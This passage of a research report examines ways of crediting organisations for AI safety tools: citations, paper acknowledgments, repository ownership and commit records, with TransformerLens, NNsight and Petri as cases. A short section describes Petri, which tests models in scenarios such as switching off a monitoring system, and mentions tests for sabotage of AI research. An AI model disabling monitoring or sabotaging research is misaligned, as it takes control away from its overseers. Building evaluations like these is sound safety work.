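No published study appears to measure uncited software use in machine-learning papers, let alone in AI safety. There is evidence that authors in the field cite general libraries. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) examined the reference lists of 250 papers and found that software such as PyTorch and scikit-learn was a recurring type of reference, but it didn't count how often authors used such software without citing it. The citation rate could well be higher in AI safety than in biology, because many safety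 tools come with a reference for users to copy. The biology figures show that citation counts can miss a large share of software use, but they aren't a sound basis for correcting a count of safety tools.

An estimator could measure p directly by combining citations with the dependency records. Suppose 100 safety papers have public code that imports TransformerLens, and 60 of them cite it. Then p is 0.6, and dividing the tool's citation count by 0.6 corrects for the missing citations. Doing this for every tool would remove much of the imbalance in the table. But authors who publish their code may also be more careful about citing other people's, in which case the true p would be lower.

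### A frozen author list

TransformerLens is an example of how citations affect the attribution share. The citation in its README, the introductory page of its repository, lists Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom as authors and gives the year as 2022. It has no version number or DOI, a permanent identifier that databases can track. An older copy of the instructions, kept in a fork (a separate copy of the repository), lists only Nanda, so the author list seems to have changed at least once. But the current citation doesn't include Bryce Meyer or Jonah Larson, who are listed as the current maintainers at the top of the same README. The README's credits section mentions only Meyer.

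TransformerLens has reached version 3, and its README now recommends a new way of loading models and calls the original deprecated. Someone who starts using the software today and follows the instructions will cite a 2022 entry for code that didn't exist in 2022. The entry lists no employers, so an estimator would have to look up where Nanda and Bloom worked at the time. Even then, the maintainers and whoever pays them would get no credit.

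NNsight is easier to score because no one has to look up job histories. Its paper has 20 authors and lists three universities: Northeastern, Mannheim and Hamburg. Universities therefore supply all of NNsight under the authors' employer rule. If each author gets an equal share and the one author with two affiliations splits his between them, Northeastern gets 92.5% of the credit, Hamburg 5% and Mannheim 2.5%.

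But the paper's author list doesn't update either. The January 2025 version lists the people who had qualified for authorship by then, so a company engineer who took over the library in 2026 wouldn't appear. An author list may also omit people who wrote the code. Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, matched authors to developer accounts in a dataset of 138,596 articles paired with code repositories. About 94% of the pairs came from Papers with Code, a site that linked preprints to their code and mostly covered machine learning. In the subset they analysed, 28.6% of articles had at least one code contributor who wasn't an author. Some of these contributors may be authors whom the matching model failed to recognise, since it missed about 5% of true matches in testing. Even so, the result suggests that author lists often omit people who built the software.

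### Whether maintenance can earn citations

Maintainers can earn citations for their work, but only if they change what users cite. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (Broekgaarden, Van-Lane and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to revise the author list at each release and to count sustained maintenance as a reason to include someone. Developers can deposit each release in Zenodo, a free archive that issues one DOI for the release and another for the software as a whole. A user who cites the release then credits the people listed as its authors. The estimator has to add together the citations to each release, or the tool will look like several small ones.

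A project can also publish a new paper. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, which reviews code along with a short article, may publish several papers about the same software as it goes through major versions. A paper on version 3 of TransformerLens could get its current maintainers into reference lists.

Updating the author list in a tool's citation entry could greatly change how much credit each organisation gets for the same work. Suppose a university writes a tool, a nonprofit takes over after the first year, and researchers cite the tool 100 times a year for four years. If the list never changes, the university gets all 400 citations. If the nonprofit's maintainers add themselves at the start of the second year, users copy the new entry, and the estimator splits each later citation equally between the two organisations, the nonprofit gets 150 citations, or 37.5%.

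Few projects seem to keep such records current. *Science-Software Linkage* (2021) looked at repositories whose README files referred to academic papers, about three quarters of them in machine learning, and found that many had never updated those references. Volunteers who maintain a library also have little reason to write a journal article about it unless they need publications for an academic career.

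### What else citations reward

Howison and Herbsleb argued, in Mockus's summary, that science rewards publications on research topics but not software maintenance, which leads to too many separate packages and too little collaboration on shared ones. A group that releases three new libraries with a paper each may get more citations than one that spent the same years maintaining a single older library. If universities and labs build more of the new tools while nonprofits and volunteers maintain more of the old ones, citations will understate what the nonprofits and volunteers supply. Van-Lane and colleagues say citations also lag real usage by months or years, so they are a poor measure of this year's supply.

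Papers that announce a tool often also contain findings, and people may cite them for the findings. The NNsight paper includes a survey of 184 interpretability papers and reports that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied relatively weak models. Someone could cite the paper for that figure without installing NNsight. Similarly, a researcher might cite Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper to show how much computing it takes to train sparse autoencoders, and a simple count would treat this as use of the autoencoders. This probably inflates the counts for well-publicised frontier lab releases more than for a small library whose paper contains little beyond the tool.

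An estimator can read the sentences around citations to identify which papers used a release. If 200 safety papers cite the release, and 20 of a random sample of 50 describe using it, the estimator can weight it at 80 uses. A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error, but the estimate is better than counting all 200 papers as users.

Affiliations can also be out of date, because a paper lists where its authors worked around the time of publication and people in this field often change jobs. If a doctoral student writes a tool and then joins a frontier lab, where maintaining it is part of the job, attributing the tool by the paper's affiliations correctly credits the university with the original work but also credits it with maintenance that the lab pays for. Using authors' current employers instead would wrongly credit the lab with writing the tool.

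### Searching the full text

Despite these faults, a citation usually means that a researcher decided a tool was worth crediting. Download counts don't show this, and automated downloads distort them. The citing paper also has a date and a subject, so an estimator can count only use by safety researchers in a given year. These are good reasons to keep citations in the estimate and to look for the uses they miss.

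Searching the full text of papers for tool names recovers many of those uses. *The software space of science* (2026) does this and treats any mention of a named tool as a sign of use, even without a formal citation. Its data come from *A large dataset of software mentions in the biomedical literature* (2022), for which Istrate and colleagues trained a language model to find software names in about 20 million papers. According to Mockus, they found 1.12 million different names in the open-access part of the collection and merged them into 97,600 tools.

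Extraction at this scale produces many errors. Druskat and colleagues (2024), in *Don't mention it*, checked samples from two mention datasets and found that 54% of the mentions in one and 23% in the other weren't to software. Mockus puts the higher figure at 46%, but even that would be too high for an estimator to use the data without cleaning it. Results are better in tests on hand-labelled articles, which use the F-score, a measure that combines how many real mentions a system finds with how many of its hits are correct. Istrate and colleagues' model scored 92% on one test, according to Mockus, and Schindler (2025) reports 86.6% for a different system. *Making Software FAIR* (2025) warns that the training data cover too few disciplines, which matters here because the large collections come mostly from biomedicine.

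Matching a software name to the right code is harder than finding the name. Istrate and colleagues matched about one mention in six to a repository, and of the 40 ambiguous matches they checked, 39 were different projects that shared a name. *OpenDORS* (2025), a dataset of research software, avoids the problem by starting from repository links in papers, which is more reliable but leaves out researchers who give only a name.

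AI safety is small enough to avoid much of this difficulty. An estimator with a list of thirty tools can search each paper for their names, common spellings and repository addresses, and then read the uncertain cases, without needing a model that can recognise any software. "TransformerLens" is distinctive enough that nearly every hit will be correct. "Inspect" is an ordinary English word, so the search should look for "Inspect AI" or the repository link. The search should include the reference list, because some authors cite software there without naming it in the text. Schindler and colleagues found that this was true of 8.5% of direct software citations.

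Mentions of software still have to be sorted by type. *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025) describes a system that tracks research by French authors and classifies each mention as using, creating or sharing software. Safety researchers would need at least one more category, for papers that discuss a tool without using it, such as literature reviews.

No published source appears to give citations, mentions and dependents for TransformerLens, NNsight or similar tools on the same date, so it is unknown whether the three measures would rank safety tools in the same order. For research software in general, Mockus compared citations with the number of projects that depend on a repository. When he linked papers to code using papers that name the repository, the rank correlation was 0.05 across 137 repositories, too small to distinguish from zero. When he used the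 DOIs that repositories list for themselves, it was 0.13 across 1,067 repositories. Both correlations are low, but Mockus cautions that the links are too sparse and biased to show that the two measures are unrelated. A supplier's estimated share could therefore change a lot depending on whether it is based on dependents or citations, and it would be unwise to report only one.

Mention searches improve the tool weight but do little for the attribution share. Of the mentions without a formal citation that Schindler and colleagues examined, only 36% included the developer's name. The sentence "we used TransformerLens" is good evidence that the authors used it, but it doesn't show who wrote, maintained or paid for it.

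## Paper acknowledgments

A paper's acknowledgments may name a funder who appears in neither the code nor the reference list. They mix three kinds of information: who funded the authors, who helped them in person, and whose tools, computers or models they used. In a paper that uses a tool, only the last is relevant to w, the tool's weight.

### What authors give thanks for

Suppose researchers use ProbeKit, the invented library from earlier, in a study. In their paper, they thank the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for a grant, a colleague for comments on a draft, and ProbeKit's developers for time on their server. The grant paid for the study, but the NSF may never have heard of ProbeKit. The comments improved the paper. Only the thanks for the server show that the researchers relied on the tool.

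Funders and helpers count towards the attribution share only when the paper introduces the tool, because they then supported the people who built it. Counting the funders of papers that only use the tool would credit it to whoever funds its users. For example, if a volunteer writes a library and 50 university groups use it on government grants, the library would look like government infrastructure.

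Paul-Hus and Desrochers (2019), in *Acknowledgements are not just thank you notes*, sorted 3,754 sentences from scientific papers into 13 categories. Funding made up 22% of the sentences, and 9% concerned materials and resources, including computing. Another 18% were disclaimers, most of which said that the funder had no role in the research. The sample was built around 20 words, some chosen because they are common in disclaimers, so these figures don't describe acknowledgments in general. They do show that keyword searches are risky, because the word "design" appeared in a disclaimer 55% of the time. A program searching for help with a study's design would often find a statement that the funder had no role in it.

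Acknowledgments of resources are most useful for identifying hosted services, which dependency graphs tend to miss. In one sentence from the sample, researchers thank two Canadian organisations for access to a supercomputer, and a safety researcher could thank the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) similarly. Credits for commercial services are harder to classify. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) separate grants from credits that researchers can spend only on the donor company's products, such as those from OpenAI's Researcher Access programme. A credit shows that a lab subsidised an experiment, but the product is usually a general-purpose model. It seems best to treat such credits like PyTorch, leaving them out of the main estimate and including them in a second one.

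### From a sentence to a funder

Extraction has four steps: find the right part of the paper, recognise the names in it, match each name to an organisation, and classify the support.

Funding statements aren't always in the acknowledgments. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 and also found funders in footnotes, separate funding sections and conflict-of-interest statements. In one paper, the acknowledgments listed several public funders, but only the disclosure statement mentioned that a company had funded the research.

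Language models are now fairly good at the second step. Trišović and Sivaloganathan tested 11 of them on 96 hand-labelled papers. GPT-5.1, the model they chose, had F-scores between 0.84 and 0.93 for five details, including the funder's name and whether the support was a grant. The scoring gave credit for partly matching names, so it may have been lenient when a model confused similar funders. Results can also change a lot with the data. In *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities* (2023), an older system was 77% accurate with one collection of acknowledgments and 35% with another.

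Matching is harder because one funder can have many names and different funders can have similar ones. The German Research Foundation and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft are the same organisation, while the Swiss and US National Science Foundations are not. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) tried to match 7.4 million distinct funder names to a register of organisations. It found at least one candidate for 1.9 million names, which covered 72% of all mentions. It failed to match only 0.1% of the names that occurred at least 1,000 times, but about 74% of the rarest. Some of the rare names are probably misspellings of large funders. Even so, the low match rate for rare names could be a problem for AI safety, where a small fund may matter a great deal to one tool and hardly appear elsewhere. Dalsgaard and colleagues also tried using language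 models to check the matches, but the models tended to confuse organisations or give wrong answers with high confidence.

The last step is to decide what kind of support each organisation gave. "Support" can mean money, equipment or encouragement, and Grassano and colleagues counted an organisation as a funder only when the text made it reasonably clear that the support was financial. The categories for funders also matter. Trišović and Sivaloganathan grouped companies with philanthropic foundations as "private", and government agencies with universities as "public". That suits their question about openness in science, but an estimator using these categories couldn't separate OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

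### Error rates

Several studies have compared the funders listed in research databases with the text of the papers. Dalsgaard and colleagues checked 250 papers by hand for Web of Science (a commercial citation database) and subsets of 100 each for OpenAlex and Dimensions.

| Database | Papers with at least one funder correctly listed | Share of all funders found | Papers with every funder found |
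|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 98% | 73% | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 95% | 64% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 96% | 60% | 48% |

Grassano and colleagues' figure of 93% for Web of Science should be compared with the first column, not with the 73%, because they counted a success whenever the database listed any funder for a paper that had one. When they compared the lists of funders, the number was wrong in 32% of cases. Web of Science more often added funders than missed them. In one paper, the authors stated that nobody had funded the study and then disclosed their institutions' past funders, and the database listed all of those as funders of the study.

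Databases can lose funding information even after copying the right paragraph. Álvarez-Bornstein, Morillo and Bordons (2017), in *Funding Acknowledgments in the Web of Science*, found that the database lost some funding details in 12% of the Spanish articles they sampled and a whole grant in 7%. Databases can also extract different information from the same paragraph. Leiden Madtrics' *Acknowledging the Difficulties* describes a paper for which Web of Science and Scopus found only a US Department of Energy grant number, while Dimensions and Crossref found only one from the American Heart Association.

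These errors would matter less if they affected all funders equally. Suppose 100 papers each thank the NSF and a small safety fund. A database that finds all 100 mentions of the NSF but only 46 of the fund has found 73% of funder mentions, the same percentage as Web of Science in the table. The fund's share of the mentions found is 32%, when it should be 50%.

None of these studies can detect a funder that the authors left out. Finding such omissions requires starting from grant records or asking the authors. Grassano and colleagues list three earlier studies of papers with a known funder, in which only 53% to 75% of the papers reported any funding. Their own survey suggests that omission is much rarer. They wrote to researchers whose cancer papers named no funder and estimated that fewer than 3% of all papers in the sample had outside funding but mentioned none of it. That is about 5% of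 the papers with outside funding, compared with 25% to 47% in the earlier studies. The survey estimate rests on 77 replies, and it may be too low because it depends on authors admitting the omission. Grant records are also imperfect, because papers can come out after researchers have sent their final report to the funder.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI safety papers. The safest course is to have a person read the few papers that introduce tools, and to use software only for the much larger number that use them. Web of Science is a poor starting point for the latter. According to Álvarez-Bornstein and colleagues, it collected funding statements only from articles and reviews. Paul-Hus and Desrochers note that it keeps an acknowledgment only if the text names a funder, so it would miss an unfunded researcher who thanks a tool's developers.

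### Who paid for NNsight and NDIF

The acknowledgments in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper on NNsight and NDIF are unusually detailed. The researchers cite one NSF award, IIS-2408455, as support for both tools. They also thank Open Philanthropy, Manifund's regranting programme and the Zuckerman Postdoctoral Fellowship, and give the initials of the authors each one supported. Open Philanthropy supported six authors, and the other two supported one each.

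| | What a coder learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An NSF award supports both tools, and three other funders support eight of the authors | The amounts, and how much of the authors' time went into the tools |
| Hosting | NDIF runs mainly on DeltaAI, a computing system at the supercomputing centre NCSA, and the New England Research Cloud hosts its website | Who pays for either service |
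| Later upkeep | Nothing specific | When the award ends, and who pays after that |

A coder can use the award number to look up the missing amount and dates in the NSF's records. But only 56.5% of the funding entries that Álvarez-Bornstein and colleagues examined included a grant number.

The acknowledgments don't state amounts, so the share attributed to each type of funder depends on how the coder reads them. If the coder credits only the award that the authors connect to the tools, governments get 100% of the credit. If the coder splits the credit equally among the four named funders and counts the fellowship as nonprofit money, governments get 25% and nonprofits get 75%. If the coder gives each of the 20 authors an equal share, then credits eight of those shares to the authors' personal funders and the rest to the NSF, governments get 60% and nonprofits get 40%. Universities get nothing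 under any of these methods, but they get all the credit under the rule that credits the authors' employers.

The first method is probably best for NNsight, because the personal grants may have paid for other research by the same people. But it may understate philanthropic support if students funded by those grants did much of the programming. Manifund's share also needs to be traced back to the donors who gave Manifund the money.

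Other documents about the project add little. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, confirms that the NSF funds NDIF and describes the service as a possible pilot for commercial or regulatory versions, but doesn't give the amount or end date of the funding. A figure caption in the memo labels NDIF "NSF-hosted", so a coder could miss NCSA's role.

Authors are sometimes clearer about computing. Dalsgaard and colleagues name the computer they used, the national programme that allocated time on it, and the five NSF grants that fund the programme. A coder can use these details to trace the computing time to its funder, but a script that counts grant numbers would credit the NSF five times for one allocation.

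### Who is missing

Acknowledgments leave out some suppliers more than others. Volunteers often release tools without a paper, as with TransformerLens, so there may be no formal acknowledgments. A README or blog post may include thanks, but there is no common rule for who should be listed. Even papers often lack acknowledgments. Trišović and Sivaloganathan studied papers that cited AI models and found no funding section or acknowledgment in 44% of them.

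Acknowledgments may undercount frontier labs' contributions the most. A lab that builds a tool pays its own staff and uses its own computers, and its researchers have little reason to thank it for either. The published studies don't measure how often this happens at AI labs, but the cancer survey suggests that employers commonly go unmentioned. Among authors who replied, 61% of those whose papers had no acknowledgments section said their employer had contributed, as did 50% of those whose papers had acknowledgments but named no funder. A lab's largest contribution may be computing, as with Gemma Scope, and authors are more likely to report computing when they describe the training than in the acknowledgments.

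One remedy is to treat an author's employer as a funder. Grassano and colleagues decided against this, but 8 of the 30 earlier studies they reviewed did something similar, for example by adding a company to the list of funders when an author worked there. For safety tools, the rule should apply to universities and nonprofits as well as labs, since they also pay salaries. Otherwise it would replace a bias against labs with a bias in their favour. The rule would also credit employers for work that people did in a personal capacity, so the estimator should report the result separately.

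Acknowledgments that thank individuals raise a similar problem. Suppose ProbeKit's developers thank an engineer at a frontier lab for fixing a memory fault. The engineer's manager may have assigned the work, or the engineer may have done it in their own time. The acknowledgment would look the same in both cases. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank several people for feedback, a tutorial and advice on servers but do not name their employers, so even finding out where they worked would take further research.

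### Why acknowledgments are still worth reading

Despite these gaps, acknowledgments can show help that other records miss. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* describes them as voluntary and mostly without formal rules, but also as a way to see informal influences that author lists don't capture.

Zhengxuan Wu got pyvene, a separate interpretability library, to work on top of NNsight, and Callum McDougall wrote an NNsight tutorial for the ARENA teaching materials. Staff at NCSA helped the NNsight team use DeltaAI. This work made the tools more useful, but much of it probably left no commits in NNsight's repository and no payments in a grant database. A measure that used only those records would give these people and organisations no credit for it.

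For each acknowledgment, an estimator can list the helper, the kind of help and the date, then ask the tool's developers how much work was involved. Dividing credit equally among everyone thanked would be a mistake, because an hour of advice would count as much as a year of free hosting. There are only a few dozen tools, so emailing their developers is manageable. If nobody replies, that part of the attribution share should stay "unknown".

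## Repository ownership and transfers between organisations

The owner rule is the quickest way to set the attribution share. It gives all the credit for a tool to the organisation whose name is on its repository. GitHub puts the owner's account name in every repository's address, so a script can collect a thousand owners in minutes. The information is public and each tool has only one owner, so two people who apply the rule should get the same answer. Reading acknowledgments takes far longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

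The rule works well for a tool that has always belonged to one organisation under its own name. It gives strange results when a tool moves to another organisation, because the repository's address shows the current owner rather than the owner when most of the work was done.

### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how language models behave. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language, such as one where the model could switch off a monitoring system. An "auditor" model then plays the people and simulates the software in the scenario, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. Anthropic's release post, *Petri* (2025), came with 111 scenarios and results for 14 models.

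Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows program, which supports people from outside Anthropic in doing safety research with its staff for a few months. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Petri's public release in October 2025, and later made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, and announced version 3.0 at the same time.

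Anthropic says the move will keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry see its results as neutral. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, which Anthropic described as a slight lead over OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers tried to reduce bias by averaging over 25 pairings of auditor and judge, drawn from five models by three companies, but still found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. The ranking may well be right, but rivals have a reason to doubt a test controlled by the company whose model scored best.

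The owner rule is hard to apply to Petri even before the transfer. Anthropic published the code under a GitHub account called `safety-research`, so a script that matches account names to companies would put Petri under "unknown", while a person who read the release post would credit Anthropic. After the transfer, the owner is Meridian Labs, so all of Petri's weight moves to nonprofits even though the same people did the past work.

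Ownership is less clear for Bloom, a related Anthropic tool that tests one chosen behaviour in more depth. In announcing the transfer, Anthropic called Bloom "our other open-source alignment tool" and said that it now works with Petri. According to the website Useful Machines, Meridian said that Bloom also moved and now runs on top of Petri. Because this account is second-hand, an estimator should check Bloom's repository before changing which organisation it is counted under.

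### Who did the work and who paid

The owner rule leaves out the people who wrote Petri. Anthropic planned for the first cohort of its Fellows program, 10 to 15 people starting in March 2025, to work full-time with its researchers for six months but "not be officially employed by Anthropic". For the cohort that began in October 2025, it advertised a stipend of $2,100 a week and said that a "third-party talent partner" would employ the fellows. The authors' employer rule, applied literally, could therefore credit a fellow's work to a staffing company that had no part in the research.

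The payer rule gives a more sensible answer. Anthropic offers fellows in its 2026 cohorts a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that is roughly $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, if the computing figure is per fellow. Any fellows who worked on Petri before its release would have been in an earlier cohort, but these rates show that Anthropic bears the main costs of a fellow's work even though it isn't the employer. An estimator should treat such work as supplied by the lab and note that it would not appear on the lab's own payroll. Over 40% of earlier fellows received full-time offers from Anthropic, so the same person may work on a tool first as a fellow and then as an employee.

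Less is known about Meridian's side. According to *Joseph J. Allaire*, a biographical article on the wiki at Kris Yotam's website, Allaire co-founded Meridian Research Labs in 2025 as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt American nonprofit. He had previously led the development of Inspect AI, which Petri is built on, at UK AISI. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Mitchell's (2026) press report, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, names Meridian's funders. American charities have to publish annual accounts but can usually withhold their donors' names, so an estimator may have to search the grant lists of likely donors. If Anthropic turned out to be a funder, the owner rule would credit Petri to a nonprofit even though a frontier lab still paid for some of it.

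It is also unclear who has written Petri's code since May 2026. The project's documentation describes Petri as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and UK AISI's Red Team, based on work by Anthropic's alignment team. A nonprofit, a government and a frontier lab therefore all have a claim to credit, but under the owner rule, only the nonprofit, Meridian Labs, is credited. The documentation doesn't give each organisation's share of the work, which would have to come from the commit history.

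### PyTorch and the foundation

Meta gave away a much larger tool in September 2022, when it moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. The Linux Foundation also received the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and Anthropic compares its transfer of Petri to that donation.

PyTorch's repository stayed at `pytorch/pytorch` after the donation because the account already had the project's name. A script that applied the owner rule mechanically, by recording the account every year, would have found no change, even though legal control had passed from a company to a nonprofit. For Petri, the rule has the opposite problem and exaggerates what changed.

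Looking up the legal owner would be more accurate, but the resulting label, "nonprofit", would be somewhat misleading. The PyTorch Foundation began with a governing board drawn from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Linux Foundation gets much of its money from member companies. Grouping PyTorch with tools funded by charitable grants would hide that large companies still pay for much of it. Meta's category is also debatable. Classifying it as a frontier lab because of the models it trains today would apply that label to work its staff did on PyTorch years earlier, when few people used the term.

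### Hugging Face and uv

An acquisition can shift credit towards a company that had no part in the original work. Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading them. As reported in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it had agreed to buy the company. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, and the US Justice Department has been asking how it would affect competition. Hugging Face remains independent until the deal closes, so an estimator who used the announcement date would credit Nvidia with months of another company's work.

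The purchase matters more to interpretability researchers than it would have a year earlier. Older versions of TransformerLens contained their own implementation of every kind of model they supported, so the library's contributors had to reimplement each new model. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the new version keeps Hugging Face's model code and wraps it in an adapter that gives researchers the same access to the model's internals. This let the library expand from roughly two dozen families of models at the 2.0 release to 48 architectures. Hugging Face's developers now supply code that TransformerLens contributors used to write themselves.

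If the deal closes, Nvidia will get credit under the owner rule for all of the Transformers library, including everything others wrote before the purchase. But the shares of the six groups won't change, because Hugging Face and Nvidia both belong under "other companies". The change would appear only in a table that lists companies by name. Transformers is general-purpose software, so it wouldn't count in the main estimate.

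A smaller acquisition will move a tool from "other companies" to "frontier labs" once it closes. TransformerLens 3.0 switched to uv, a program from the startup Astral that installs and manages Python packages. OpenAI agreed to buy Astral in March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported that the deal had not yet closed, and OpenAI said that the two would remain separate companies until it did. Neither company appears to have announced the closing since, so it is safest to record Astral as uv's owner and OpenAI as the agreed buyer.

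This should have almost no effect on an estimate of safety infrastructure. Larson mentions uv only in a part of the announcement meant for contributors, and researchers can use TransformerLens without it. The main estimate would exclude uv because it is general-purpose software and because only developers need it. The same change of category could matter more for other OpenAI purchases. The programmer Simon Willison lists two more from the preceding three months that involve open-source projects. One is Promptfoo, which developers use to test AI applications for faults and weaknesses. The other is OpenClaw, where OpenAI hired the project's creator and is moving the project to a foundation. The owner rule would credit OpenClaw to the foundation, even though the project's creator now works for OpenAI.

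### Three ways to date ownership

For these cases, an estimator needs a rule on whether to credit a tool to its owner at release, its owner today, or whoever owned it when each piece of work was done.

| | Owner at release | Owner in October 2026 | Owner at the time of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Anthropic | Meridian Labs | Anthropic until May 2026, then Meridian Labs |
| PyTorch | Meta | PyTorch Foundation | Meta until September 2022, then the foundation |
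| Transformers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then Nvidia if the deal closes |

The third rule needs a measure of work. If h(i,t) is the number of hours that people spent on tool i in month t, and o(i,t) is the tool's owner in that month, then supplier k's attribution share is

$$a(i,k) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,o(i,t)=k} h(i,t)}{\sum_t h(i,t)}$$

In an invented example, a frontier lab spends 6,000 hours on tool A and gives it to a nonprofit, under which the tool receives another 2,000 hours. A small company spends 6,000 hours on tool B and sells it to the same lab, under which it also receives another 2,000. The lab's attribution share for each tool is then:

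| | Owner at release | Owner today | Owner at the time of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the lab gave away | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| B, which the lab bought | 0% | 100% | 25% |

If each repository is credited to its current owner, the lab gets no credit for the 6,000 hours it spent on A, which it gave away, and full credit for the 6,000 hours that others spent on B, which it bought. The purchase price could reasonably count as some contribution, since investors may fund open-source companies in the hope of such a sale. However, the money goes to the previous shareholders for work they have already released, and much of it may pay for customers or staff rather than for the open tools.

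Crediting the owner at release avoids these problems but ignores everything that happens later. A nonprofit could maintain a repository that another organisation released for twenty years and get no credit. The rule is still useful for finding out which kinds of organisation start new tools.

The third rule is the best of the three for measuring supply, because a transfer affects only the credit for later work. The choice of rule can change the lab's average share substantially. If A has three times the weight of B, the lab gets 75% under the first rule, 25% under the second and 62.5% under the third. If the weights are equal, it gets 50% under all three, which could hide the effect of the choice.

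Hours are rarely public, and counting months instead can give quite different answers depending on the start date. Suppose people worked on Petri at a steady pace from March 2025, when the first fellows were due to start. By October 2026, Anthropic would have owned it for about 14 months and Meridian for 5, giving Anthropic 74%. If the count starts with the public release, Anthropic has 7 months out of 12, or 58%. A steady pace is unlikely, however, because version 3.0 changed much of Petri's architecture and came out with the transfer, so most of the work on it must have been done before then. If Meridian's staff did that work, the third rule would credit it to Anthropic.

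The rule also depends on old ownership records. GitHub can redirect a repository's old address to its new one, so a script that follows a link in a 2025 paper may reach the 2026 owner's account. An estimator should keep a dated list of each tool's owners and check it against release posts and archived copies of the pages. This would take perhaps a day for a few dozen tools.

Any measure of who could close a tool off or let it decay should still use the current owner. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. Astral likewise says that OpenAI will continue to support its open-source tools. These promises are needed only because ownership matters. It matters less for code under a permissive licence, because anyone can copy the code and continue developing it if the new owner loses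 interest. Willison quotes a statement that the worst case for Astral's tools is "fork and move on". He is optimistic about their future, though he notes that OpenAI has little track record of maintaining open-source projects. A hosted service depends more on its owner, because copying its code doesn't provide its computers or data.

### What a donation is worth

Anthropic's donation of Petri can be seen as a lasting contribution, because Anthropic paid for the tool's development and other researchers will benefit from that work for as long as they use it, whoever owns it. On this view, the transfer adds to the contribution, because Meridian can offer a neutrality that no frontier lab can. Anthropic also gave up something valuable, since, as Mitchell points out, it no longer directly controls a tool that it uses to assess its own models.

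Donating a repository can also move the cost of its upkeep to someone else. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If it continues to do so while Meridian's donors pay for maintenance, Anthropic gets a working tool without having to maintain it. If those donors include a government or a charity, money meant for safety research would be paying for part of a lab's testing.

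Both readings can be true of the same tool. Under either, the work that Anthropic paid for before May 2026 belongs in its share of the stock, whatever its motives were. The readings differ on the flow since then, for which Meridian's accounts would be the most direct evidence. If Anthropic gives Meridian about as much as Petri's upkeep costs, or if its engineers still do most of the maintenance during working hours, it hasn't passed on the cost. If Anthropic provides neither money nor labour and still relies on the tool, the second reading looks much stronger.

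If OpenAI or Google DeepMind started to improve Petri only after the transfer, that would be evidence that Anthropic's ownership had discouraged them and that neutral ownership had brought them in. A growing backlog of unfixed faults would suggest that the new owner lacked the resources to maintain Petri.

Continued work by the donor is hard to interpret, because a company whose engineers write most of a project's code can still steer it after giving it away. The donation would then be less of a sacrifice, though the engineers' work would still count as supply. Petri has had its new owner for only five months, which is too short to judge. PyTorch has four years of commits since its donation, enough to show whether Meta's engineers kept contributing.

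## Contributor affiliations from commit records

Commits record who changed a tool's code and when, which can't be learned from the owner's name. For example, Meta contributed less to PyTorch after giving it to a foundation, and makers of AI chips contributed more, according to research cited in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024).

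To turn commits into attribution shares, an estimator collects them, works out which names belong to the same person, finds out where each person worked at the time, and adds up the work for each employer. The share of tool i that goes to supplier k is

$$a(i,k) = \frac{\sum_{c:\,e(c)=k} x(c)}{\sum_c x(c)}$$

The sums run over the commits c to tool i. The affiliation of the commit's author on the date of the commit is e(c), and x(c) is the size of the commit, which is always 1 if the unit is commits and the number of lines if the unit is lines of code. Commits by people whose affiliation nobody can find count toward "unknown".

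### Collecting the commits

Osborne and colleagues used GitHub's API to get the date, author name, email address and changed lines of every commit to PyTorch, Google's similar framework TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Their data run to 12 September 2022, when Meta still hosted PyTorch. By then TensorFlow had 135,051 commits, PyTorch had 51,538 and Transformers had 10,609.

Some commits don't represent work on the tool. Many projects use bots, automated accounts that make routine changes. Osborne and colleagues removed bot commits, which made up 28% of TensorFlow's commits and less than 2% of those in each of the other two projects. A repository that begins as a copy of another also inherits its old commits. In *Which contributions count?*, Young, Trujillo and colleagues (2021) found that the websites of several DjangoCon conferences still listed the people who had built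 the 2017 site.

Excluding bot accounts can also exclude work done by people. If a company develops a tool in a private repository, an automated account may copy its employees' changes to the public one. Anyone estimating affiliations should check what the busiest bots did before discarding their commits.

### Merging one person's identities

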